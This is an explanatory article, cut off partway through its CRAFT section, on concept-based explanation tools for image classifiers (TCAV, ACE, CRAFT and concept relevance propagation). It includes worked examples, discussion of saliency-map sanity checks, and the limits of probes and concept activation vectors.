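# Concept-based explanation tools for image models: TCAV, ACE, CRAFT and concept relevance propagation

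## What concept-based explanations try to show

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. Nobody writes a rule for recognising zebras, so there is no rule to consult when the network gets a picture wrong. Concept-based explanation methods describe predictions through visual properties people can name, called concepts. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of more than thirty such methods, Schwalbe (2022) counts scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours as concepts, for example "rainy", "leg", "wooden" and "striped".

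Four of the best-known tools are TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) and concept relevance propagation, or CRP. They came out between 2017 and 2023, and each represents a concept with a different object inside the network. Much of the practical interest is in catching errors. A classifier can reach high accuracy through a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but that the model should not rely on, such as a watermark on most pictures of one class. Measuring accuracy on more pictures from the same source will not expose the shortcut, but a list of the concepts behind the prediction might.

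### One image through a network

VGG-16, an older convolutional network that appears often in this literature, receives a photograph of a zebra as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. The numbers that a layer outputs for a given image are called the layer's activation.

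The computing units in a convolutional layer are filters, small grids of weights that slide across the incoming numbers. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative (a step called ReLU). The map of these outputs is a channel. Its values are high where the filter's pattern occurs and zero or low elsewhere, so people often treat a channel as a feature detector. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions, so the zebra's activation there is a list of 100,352 numbers, or a point in a space of that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of the layer's outputs, so "stripes" could correspond to a direction even if no single channel responds to stripes alone.

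The remaining layers turn this activation into one logit per class, the raw score that a final step converts into a probability. If $h_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for image $x$, the gradient

$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}$$

is the rate at which the logit changes when the pixel at position $(a,b)$ changes slightly. For a linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ the gradient is simply $(w_1, w_2)$, whatever the input. In a deep network it differs from image to image and holds only for small changes. Nothing restricts it to pixels, either: one can ask how the logit responds when a middle layer's activation moves in some direction, and TCAV does exactly that.

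### Saliency maps

Before concept methods, the usual explanation of an image prediction was a saliency map, a heatmap of how much each pixel or region mattered to that prediction. The simplest version plots the gradient. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the input image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradient entries to zero as they pass back through each ReLU. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the basis of concept relevance propagation, divides the output score among the units of each layer, from the output back to the pixels.

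All of these show where the evidence lies, but not what the model recognised there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that estimates age from faces. For a small child, a young adult and a person over sixty, the heatmap highlights the same region around the eyes. The paper's CRP analysis indicated that the network had picked up large irides in the child, more visible white of the eye in the young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs in the oldest face. In a similar example with birds, the heatmap for a Northern Flicker highlights the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but a viewer cannot tell whether colour or shape mattered, or how either compares with the plumage. Maps for other birds highlighted the head or upper body almost regardless of the species.

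A saliency map also covers only one image. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV, that someone who wants to learn whether ears matter for "cat" in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. To test how reliable such impressions are, they trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and used accuracy on caption-free pictures to estimate whether a network depended more on the image or on the caption. Fifty online workers then judged from saliency maps which of the two mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test covered only two kinds of map and three classes, and no group of workers read TCAV scores for comparison,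 so it is stronger evidence against saliency maps than for TCAV.

### The randomisation tests and the replies to them

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) raised a more basic doubt, that some saliency maps might hardly depend on the model at all. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that describes what the network learned should change a great deal as the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps barely did, whether or not the method was combined with GradCAM. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of the bird in the test picture stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was scrambled almost at once.

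They also trained networks on shuffled labels to over 95% training accuracy, which a network can only reach by memorising. Guided Backpropagation maps from these networks still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. An edge detector, which uses no model or training, produced images much like those of the failing methods. A map can look convincing because it redraws the object's outline, which is in the photograph whether or not the network has learned anything.

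Later work weakened the verdict on individual methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient in occlusion tests, which blur the supposedly important regions and measure the effect on the output. They gave two reasons why this conflicts with the results of the randomisation checks. First, the usual measure of similarity between maps contains a covariance term, so a map of pure noise gets a nearly perfect score for "changing" because it is uncorrelated with anything. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a picture, no classifier on top of them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, a network with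 connections that skip over layers, even the logits stayed strongly correlated after they randomised one layer.

The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed these tests. Their maps highlighted the right object and differed visibly from those of a random network.

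Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Been Kim is an author of both TCAV and the sanity checks, and Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek are authors of both CRP and the reply, which defends the method CRP rests on. Still, their positions are compatible. Neither a high nor a low score on the randomisation test settles whether a map is good, and neither side defended trusting a map because it looks right. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI classifiers, cites further evidence against that practice. In a benchmark that removed the most salient pixels and retrained the network, several methods did about as well as a random ranking. Attacks can also alter a map through changes to the image too small to see. The study adds that removal tests are themselves sensitive to what replaces the missing pixels. Concept tools have the same problem whenever someone evaluates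 them by deletion.

### Circuits

Circuit analysis is more ambitious, as it tries to work out what each unit computes and from which inputs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found a unit that responds to cars. Its incoming weights favour window detectors at the top of its field of view and wheel detectors at the bottom, so the weights show how the network combines these parts to detect a car. In the next layer, the car signal spreads across several units that mainly detect dogs. Another unit responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Units like this, with several unrelated triggers, are called polysemantic. They complicate both circuit analysis and any tool that treats one channel as one concept.

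Current definitions of a circuit add a test of whether it is faithful. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) studies vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and defines a circuit as a subset of the connections between the network's components. The circuit is faithful if the network's performance stays within a small tolerance of the original when only those connections carry information about the object. Every other connection carries the signal from an edited copy of the image, with the object cut out and the gap painted over. The paper distinguishes this approach from earlier vision work that lists the important neurons without the connections between them.

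### Four questions about a prediction

Suppose a model labels the zebra photograph "zebra" and someone suggests that stripes are the reason. This explanation can mean several things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

- Where is the evidence? The answer is a region of the image, such as the flank.
- Is the concept encoded? It is if one can read the presence of stripes from the activation of some layer.
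- Is the concept used? It is if the prediction depends on it, so that a change in the stripes, or in their trace in the activation, changes the logit.
- How is it computed? The answer names the units that detect stripes, their inputs, and the route from them to the logit.

The easiest mistake is to assume that a network uses every concept it encodes. Researchers usually use a linear probe to establish that a concept is encoded. The probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations while the network stays fixed. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows how much encoding and use can differ. Standard networks trained on ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify by texture when shape and texture indicate different classes. Yet in the convolutional layers of AlexNet, one of these networks, probes identified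 the shape in 77.9% of cases and the texture in 65.6%. In ResNet-50 the order was reversed, at 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture, but shape was still easy to decode. Shape accuracy fell in AlexNet's final layers, which fits the idea that the network's classification layers discard much of what the earlier layers encode.

A probe can succeed even on an untrained network, because random filters still preserve much of the information in an image. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and decoded shape and texture with over 60% accuracy on a dataset where chance is 4.3%. To show what training produced, a probe's accuracy must be compared at least with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network. Even then, it doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

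Showing that a model uses a concept requires intervening on the model. The same problem arose in work on language models, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to find the direction from which a probe reads a feature, remove it from the representation, and measure how much performance drops.

Even then, the choice of direction matters. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) separates the direction along which a network writes a concept into its activations from the direction that best reads it out. A toy layer with two units shows why they differ. Suppose the concept adds multiples of $(1, 0)$ to the activation and an unrelated disturbance adds multiples of $(1, 1)$. The best reading direction is $(1, -1)$, because its dot product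 is 0 with the disturbance and 1 with the concept. But moving the activation along $(1, -1)$ also lowers the second unit, which the concept doesn't affect, and the logit may respond to that change. Tools like TCAV find a reading direction and then measure the logit's response along it, so they can be right that a concept is encoded but wrong about how much the model uses it.

Neither a probe nor an intervention on one direction shows how the network computes a concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), also on language models, argues that a probe's score is a single number showing whether a concept is encoded, and that finding the mechanism behind it requires tracing the features and connections that feed it.

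The table matches the four tools to these questions. An entry in the last column means that the tool's output is meant to help answer the question. Checking whether the answer is correct requires evidence from outside the tool.

| Tool | Who supplies the concept | What stands for it in the network | Output concerns | Questions addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | The user, through example images | A direction in a layer's activation space | A class | Encoded, used |
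| ACE | The tool, from segments of a class's images; a person names the result | A cluster of segment activations | A class | Encoded, used |
| CRAFT | The tool, from crops of a class's images; a person names the result | A factor from a matrix factorisation of activations | A class, with heatmaps for single images | Where, encoded, used |
| CRP | The network's existing channels; a person names them from reference images | A channel | One image | Where, used, and part of how |

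## TCAV: testing a concept that the user supplies

TCAV tests a user's guess that a concept matters to one of a network's classes. For example, a user who suspects that stripes matter to the "zebra" class collects pictures of striped things, and TCAV returns a number between 0 and 1 for the class as a whole. The network needs no retraining. The user's pictures define the concept, so it doesn't have to be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data.

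### From pictures to a vector

The user gathers two sets of images, one showing the concept and one of random pictures. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine in one of their tests, and Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for an interpretability library, uses 120 for each of three textures (striped, zigzagged and dotted). The user also picks a layer $l$, runs both sets through the network and records the activation $f_l(x)$ of each image $x$ at that layer. In a convolutional layer, TCAV flattens the activation's positions and channels into one vector.

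A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart from their activations alone. It looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$w \cdot f_l(x) + b > 0$$

for the concept images and below zero for the random ones. The points where the sum equals zero form a flat boundary between the two sets, and $w$ is the normal to that boundary, meaning that it stands at a right angle to it. Scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the concept images, this normal is the concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$ for concept $C$. A step along the CAV raises the classifier's output faster than a step of the same length in any other direction.

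Wenkmann and Garreau report in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) that the original TCAV code trains a linear support vector machine by default. Logistic regression is a common alternative. Some later variants use no classifier and instead subtract the average random activation from the average concept activation.

No zebra picture is needed up to this point. The same CAV for stripes can serve for tigers, or for any other class.

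### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

The zebra pictures come in at the second stage. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the part of the network that turns the activation at layer $l$ into the logit of class $k$. The concept sensitivity of an image is the rate at which this logit changes when its activation moves along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

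The right-hand side is what the software computes. It takes the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation and multiplies it with the CAV entry by entry before adding up the results. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which the result is positive:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of images in } X_k \text{ with positive concept sensitivity}}{\text{number of images in } X_k}$$

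Suppose a layer has only two units and the CAV for stripes is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Four zebra images have these gradients:

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Dot product with the CAV | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.80 + 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.35) | 0.24 − 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.3) | −0.40 + 0.18 | −0.22 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.32 + 0.06 | 0.38 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. This means that a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra logit for three quarters of these zebra images. The score doesn't measure what share of the decision stripes account for, or what share of the images contain stripes. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0 as mostly negative, and near 0.5 as neutral.

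### What the score leaves out

The TCAV score is the fraction of images with a positive sensitivity, regardless of its size. Image 2, with a sensitivity of 0.03, adds as much to the score as image 1, with 1.10. A concept that raises every image's logit by a trivial amount scores 1.0 and outranks one that raises three logits out of four by a lot. Ranking concepts by TCAV score therefore orders them by how consistent their effect is, and a higher-ranked concept may have a smaller effect. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could take magnitude into account, but the score they define and report does not.

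Sensitivities close to zero also make the score unstable. Rotating the CAV in the example by five degrees, to about $(0.74, 0.67)$, changes the sensitivity of image 2 from 0.03 to −0.01, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.50. A new batch of random images can rotate a CAV like this. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that users may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

A gradient also describes only what happens close to the current activation. Suppose the zebra logit rises with the amount of stripes $s$ until $s = 1$ and then levels off, so that $h(s) = \min(s, 1)$. In photographs with $s = 3$, adding a few more stripes changes nothing, so the sensitivity is 0. TCAV counts only values above 0, so the score is also 0, which normally means that the concept works against the class. Yet removing the stripes would lower the logit from 1 to 0. TCAV measures whether more of a concept would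 raise the logit, so it can miss a concept that the prediction depends on if that concept is already abundant in the class's pictures.

### The significance test

On its own, the 0.75 in the example is weak evidence. The direction $(0.6, -0.8)$ also scores 0.75, with sensitivities of 0.20, 0.46, −0.54 and 0.16, even though it is at a right angle to the CAV and a step along it doesn't change the stripe classifier's output. Any two sets of pictures will yield a CAV, even if both are random, and when the gradients of a class point in similar directions, a meaningless CAV can score close to 0 or 1. The scores are 0.5 only when averaged over many random directions, because each direction is as likely as its opposite and their two scores add up to 1 if no sensitivity is exactly zero.

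Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against a different batch of random images each time. They compute a TCAV score for each run and apply a two-sided t-test to check whether the average differs from 0.5. For $n$ runs with average score $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

The test is two-sided because a score well below 0.5 is also a finding. The TCAV paper also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, here two, so 0.05 becomes 0.025. In GoogLeNet, one of the two ImageNet classifiers studied, the CAV for "dotted" initially had a high score for zebras in one of the middle layers, but it failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes were consistently the most important concept for zebras.

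Researchers often run a version that takes less computation. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of random CAVs, which come from classifiers trained to separate one random set from another. They accept a concept if Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gives a p-value below 0.01. The average score of the random CAVs, which they call the null, is usually very close to 0.5. In the documentation for Kim and colleagues' code, the sample call sets the number of random experiments to two. A t-test on two scores can detect almost nothing, so anyone who copies that line needs a higher number.

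The test is easy to pass. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average score of 0.52 gives $t \approx 4.5$, which is highly significant but practically no different from chance. A correction for two hypotheses is also far too weak for someone who tries twenty concepts in ten layers. The concept images usually stay the same in every run, so anything they have in common by accident affects all the CAVs, and new random images won't average it out. Repeating the procedure with random images in place of the concept images would show how often that happens.

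### Choosing a layer

A CAV and its score are specific to one layer. Nicolson and colleagues show that results can differ greatly between layers, using Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. They tested whether the concept "cross" affects the class "solid red squares" in a small convolutional network. Crosses appeared to raise the class's logit in one layer and lower it in the next, although the classifiers could recognise shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes appeared to make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely in a late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to stripes. The classifiers recognised stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested.

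Such contradictions occur in a minority of cases. Across 6 ImageNet classes and 16 concepts, the layers split evenly between positive and negative influence in only 2.1% of cases. In 14%, at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite influence to the rest. This is still often enough to make it unsafe to rely on a score from a single layer, and Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs for several layers.

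The layer nearest the output is a poor choice for TCAV if no non-linear step follows it, even though its influence on the logit is the most direct. In that case, the logit is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so its gradient with respect to them is the same for every image. All images then have the same concept sensitivity, and the score for any single CAV is exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out for this reason.

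### Choosing the images

The random images influence a CAV as much as the concept images do, because the classifier learns whatever separates the two sets. If the striped images are close-ups of fabric and the random ones are landscapes, the CAV may partly represent "close-up".

Relative CAVs use images of related concepts as counterexamples instead of random pictures. For stripes, Kim and colleagues train the classifier to separate striped textures from a pool of dotted and meshed ones. Because all of these are textures, the classifier can't succeed by recognising texture in general and has to rely on what distinguishes stripes. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including the tests on zebras. They recommend them for overlapping concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs point in similar directions.

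A high relative score for stripes then means that moving from dots and meshes towards stripes raises the zebra logit. Stripes may raise it, or dots may lower it while stripes have no effect. Adding another texture to the pool can change the score even if the network and the striped pictures stay the same.

The choice of counterexamples can also make a CAV unreliable. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and built CAVs for features that dermatologists look for in skin lesions. With random lesion images as counterexamples, the classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%. But the CAVs for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", which should be opposites, were then more similar to each other than to those of the other concepts. Nicolson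 and colleagues suspect this happened because both had the same counterexamples. If so, both CAVs may mostly have represented the presence of any vascular structures. The TCAV scores looked much the same with either set of counterexamples, so a user could not have detected the problem from the scores alone.

A CAV also depends on where the concept appears in the pictures, because flattening gives each location in the layer its own weights. In another test on Elements, Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with the class "striped triangles on the left". A CAV from pictures with stripes on the left got a high score for this class, while one from pictures with stripes on the right often did no better than random CAVs. This helps users test whether position affects the network's output, but it can mislead them if their concept pictures all happen to show the object in the same place.

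Finally, the score depends on which images are used to represent the class. Kim and colleagues altered random noise and photographs of other things until the network classified them as zebras. The TCAV scores for stripes had a different distribution on these images than on real zebra photographs.

### Checking that a CAV matches its concept

One way Kim and colleagues checked their CAVs by eye was to sort pictures not used in training by the cosine similarity between each picture's activation and the CAV. This similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which may relate to the suits and ties that CEOs wear. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

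The second check started from a random image and adjusted its pixels to move the activation as far as possible along the CAV. The resulting images for "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky" contained patterns resembling those concepts.

Both checks show that the CAVs are related to their concepts, but neither shows that they represent only those concepts. A CAV for "CEO" that favours pinstripes may also represent something that appears with CEOs in photographs, and Kim and colleagues suggest sorting to find such biases in the example images. The person looking at the pictures also knows which concept to expect. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) argue that this invites confirmation bias, and that users question user-supplied concepts less than those a tool finds, which somebody has to interpret before naming.

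In the same two checks on a ResNet-50, the pictures closest to the CAV for "car" were street scenes with roads and buildings. The synthesised images showed cars with stretches of road, boats with water, and horses with grass or hay.

They then built deliberately wrong CAVs, using only pictures without the concept. For "horse", they first trained a classifier on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. Next, they collected 50 horse-free pictures that it had misclassified as horse pictures, and trained a second classifier to tell these from other horse-free pictures. Across 148 concepts, the second classifiers detected the concept in new pictures with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the first. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet".

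So 80% accuracy doesn't prove that a CAV represents its concept. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much of an ordinary CAV is background. The ordinary classifier chose the pictures for the second classifier, so some similarity between their CAVs is almost inevitable. A cow mistaken for a horse also shares more than the meadow with it, such as four legs and a brown coat. These features are correlated with horses, but most people would also call them part of what a horse looks like.

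### Classifier accuracy and the TCAV score

TCAV produces two numbers that are easy to confuse. The classifier's accuracy on new pictures is evidence of whether the layer encodes the concept, and the TCAV score is evidence of whether the network uses the concept for a class, a distinction that Schnoor and colleagues also draw. Accuracy has to be measured on pictures the classifier hasn't seen, because the layer has so many more dimensions than there are training pictures that separating those pictures is trivial. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could separate them perfectly for all 148 concepts.

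Kim and colleagues used the accuracy of each concept's classifier to estimate where in a network the concept becomes available. They tested each classifier on a held-out set one third the size of its training set. Colours were easy to recognise in every layer. Accuracy for people and objects was lower in the early layers and rose towards the output, in line with the older finding that early layers detect simple patterns such as edges and later layers combine them. Nicolson and colleagues found much the same on the Elements dataset, where colours were easy to classify in every layer and shapes and textures were harder in an early one. In their melanoma model, however, accuracy fell in later layers for dark corners and dark borders, two artefacts of the photographs.

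Kim and colleagues treat these accuracies as a lower bound on how well a layer encodes a concept, since the layer can encode it in a form that no linear classifier can detect. As with any probe, high accuracy may not be a result of the network's training.

A CAV has one accuracy but a separate score for each class. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed scores for the concept "dog" in all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 117 of which are dog breeds. In a slight change to the original method, they calculated each score from pictures of dogs instead of pictures of the class. Moving the activation in one late layer towards "dog" raised the prediction about 70% of the time for the breeds and close to 50% of the time for most other classes. The layer encodes "dog" regardless of the class being tested, but the network uses it mainly for dogs. Several other late layers showed no clear rise for the breeds.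 The researchers attributed this to CAVs that fit the concept poorly, since accuracy tends to increase towards the output.

High CAV accuracy and a high TCAV score do not prove that a network uses a concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which triangles came in several colours but were the only red shapes. For the class "striped triangles", the concepts "striped" and "triangle" got high scores, as they should, but so did "red", which is not part of the class definition. In a network trained without the link between red and triangles, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for "red" misleading. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in somewhat similar directions, so a step towards red was partly a step towards triangles. The network also classified all 2,374 test images of striped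 triangles correctly, which makes it unlikely that it relied on colour.

That argument isn't conclusive, because perfect accuracy shows only that the network doesn't need red to recognise a striped triangle. Red may still raise the logit, and training did nothing to discourage this, since every red shape in the training data was a triangle. Deciding between the two readings would require changing the pictures themselves, for example by recolouring a blue striped triangle red and measuring the change in the logit.

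## ACE and CRAFT: extracting concepts from activations

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of, while ACE and CRAFT search for concepts. Both tools cut up the images of one class, look for patterns that recur in the activations of the pieces, and return each pattern as a group of similar pieces, which a person then names. This can turn up concepts that few users would have tested. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) applied ACE to Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet, and found that the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers then checked 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48.

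### Three requirements for a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues don't attempt a precise definition of a concept. They list three properties that the concepts in an explanation should have:

- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept makes sense on its own, and different people see the same thing in it. A patch of fur qualifies, but a single pixel doesn't.
- Coherency: examples of the concept look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts.
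- Importance: the concept has to be present for the network to predict the class correctly.

Meaningfulness and coherency describe how people see the examples, and only importance concerns the prediction. ACE measures importance with the TCAV score, which doesn't quite fit the definition of importance, because a concept can be necessary for a prediction and still have a concept sensitivity of zero. This happened with the stripes in the earlier example, where the zebra logit had levelled off.

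### How ACE works

ACE needs a trained classifier and some images of one class. With the settings that Ghorbani and colleagues used for ImageNet, it goes through these steps:

1. Segment the images. ACE takes 50 random training images of the class and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It uses SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The coarse cut is meant to catch whole objects, and the finer ones parts and textures. Each image yields 145 segments, so the class yields 7,250.
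2. Resize the segments. The network only accepts images of a fixed size, so ACE enlarges each segment to that size without keeping its proportions. Segments have irregular outlines, and a uniform grey fills the rest of the frame.
3. Compute activations. Each segment goes through the network separately, and ACE records its activation at a late layer called "mixed_8". Earlier research had found that distances between activations in such layers agree fairly well with how similar two pictures look to people.
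4. Cluster the activations. ACE uses k-means, which places $k$ centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Here $k$ is 25.
5. Remove outliers. In each cluster, only the 40 segments nearest to the centre remain. ACE also drops clusters that are very small or whose segments come from only a few images, such as a patch of grass that appears in a single picture of a police van.
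6. Rank the clusters. The remaining segments of each cluster serve as the concept images for TCAV, and ACE sorts the clusters by their TCAV scores.

For police vans, the top concepts included the tyres and the police logo, while the asphalt under the van was unimportant. For carousels, the lights ranked above the seats.

Step 5 keeps a cluster if it meets any of three conditions: its segments come from more than half of the images; they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images; or there are more than twice as many segments as images. A reimplementation of ACE has to count the segments before trimming each cluster to 40, because a trimmed cluster could never have more segments than the 50 images.

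### Where ACE goes wrong

The trimming discards most of the data. Keeping 40 segments in each of 25 clusters leaves 1,000 of the original 7,250, or 14%, before ACE drops any clusters. An average cluster starts with 290 segments, so the user sees only the most typical seventh, which will look more coherent than the full cluster. In the 2023 paper that introduced CRAFT, Fel, Picard and colleagues list this loss of information among their objections to ACE.

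They also object to the grey filler because it can affect the activation. Two segments may end up in the same cluster because their outlines leave similar grey areas. The filler can also affect the ranking. If the random images used for the CAV are ordinary photographs, the classifier can tell them from the segments by the grey alone, and the CAV then partly represents "cut-out on a grey background".

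Resizing has a similar effect. A segment from the finest segmentation covers about 1/80 of the image, so ACE enlarges it about ninefold in each direction. A network trained on whole photographs has rarely seen fur or asphalt at that scale. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and proportions.

K-means puts each segment into exactly one cluster, so a segment that contains a wheel and some road has to go into a wheel cluster, a road cluster, or a cluster of wheels on roads.

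The user also has to choose the layer and the number of clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and chose "mixed_8", because earlier layers were better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects. They also tried Affinity Propagation, which chooses the number of clusters itself, but it typically produced between 30 and 70 clusters that they then had to merge, and k-means with 25 clusters gave better results.

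Some clusters made no sense to people, although none of these ranked among the five most important concepts in any of the 100 classes studied. Others looked like duplicates. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three differently or ACE should have merged them.

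Because ACE handles each class separately, it doesn't show which concepts several classes share. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive tool for ImageNet that finds these shared concepts. The tool runs ACE on each class, removes concepts whose TCAV scores fail a t-test, and clusters the rest across classes. White wolves and Samoyeds, for example, share a concept of white fur.

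### CRAFT: crops and non-negative matrix factorisation

CRAFT follows the same plan as ACE but replaces almost every step. It starts with the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies. It then takes random rectangular crops instead of segments and enlarges them to the input size. Crops need no filler, and Fel and colleagues point out that modern networks are often trained on crops.

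In a convolutional network, CRAFT averages each channel over all positions, so a crop's activation becomes a list of $p$ numbers, one per channel. A concept's position within the crop then no longer matters, whereas it can affect a CAV.

A rectangular crop usually shows more than one thing, so CRAFT uses a method that allows mixtures, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). NMF approximates the activation of every crop as a weighted sum of the same few concept vectors. It fits the vectors and weights together to minimise the total squared error, and neither may contain negative numbers.

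Let $A$ be the table of activations, with one row for each of $n$ crops and one column for each channel. NMF looks for two smaller tables, $U$ and $W$, such that $A \approx UW^\top$:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^\top \rVert_F^2$$

The double bars with the subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each of the $r$ columns of $W$ is a concept vector, and together they form the concept bank. Each row of $U$ holds the coefficients of one crop, which give the amount of each concept in that crop. Fel and colleagues set $r$ to 25 in all their experiments.

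Take a layer with three channels and a bank of two concept vectors, $(1, 0, 1)$ for stripes and $(0, 1, 0)$ for grass. An image with the activation $(2, 1, 2)$ then has the coefficients 2 and 1, because

$$(2, 1, 2) = 2 \cdot (1, 0, 1) + 1 \cdot (0, 1, 0)$$

Because negative numbers are not allowed, concepts can only add to each other. If they were allowed, an image might be described as "a lot of zebra minus some grass", which is hard to interpret. The constraint also tends to produce many zeros, so most crops contain only some of the concepts and most concepts involve only some of the channels.

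To name a concept, the user looks at the crops with the largest coefficients for it. For the "chain saw" class, Fel and colleagues interpreted the main concepts as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. For a new image, CRAFT keeps the concept bank fixed and fits the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce the image's activation.

No known efficient algorithm always finds the best factorisation. In practice, the software fixes one table, optimises the other, and alternates until the error stops falling. Different runs can produce different concept banks. Fel and colleagues report little variation between runs in their experiments, but they warn that the solution is not guaranteed to be unique.

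The CRAFT paper also tests the method on a ResNet-50 with random weights. The top three concepts for "chain saw" in that network were mainly groups of crops with similar colours, and the paper concludes that CRAFT passes the randomisation test. The comparison was made by eye and covered only one class. The dispute over saliency maps also showed that passing such a test rules out only the crudest failures.

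### Recursion: splitting a concept in an earlier layer

Some concepts in a late layer are hard to interpret because they mix several things. Fel and colleagues attribute this to how classifiers are trained. To separate the classes, the network gradually pulls together the activations of all images in a class and loses distinctions between their parts.

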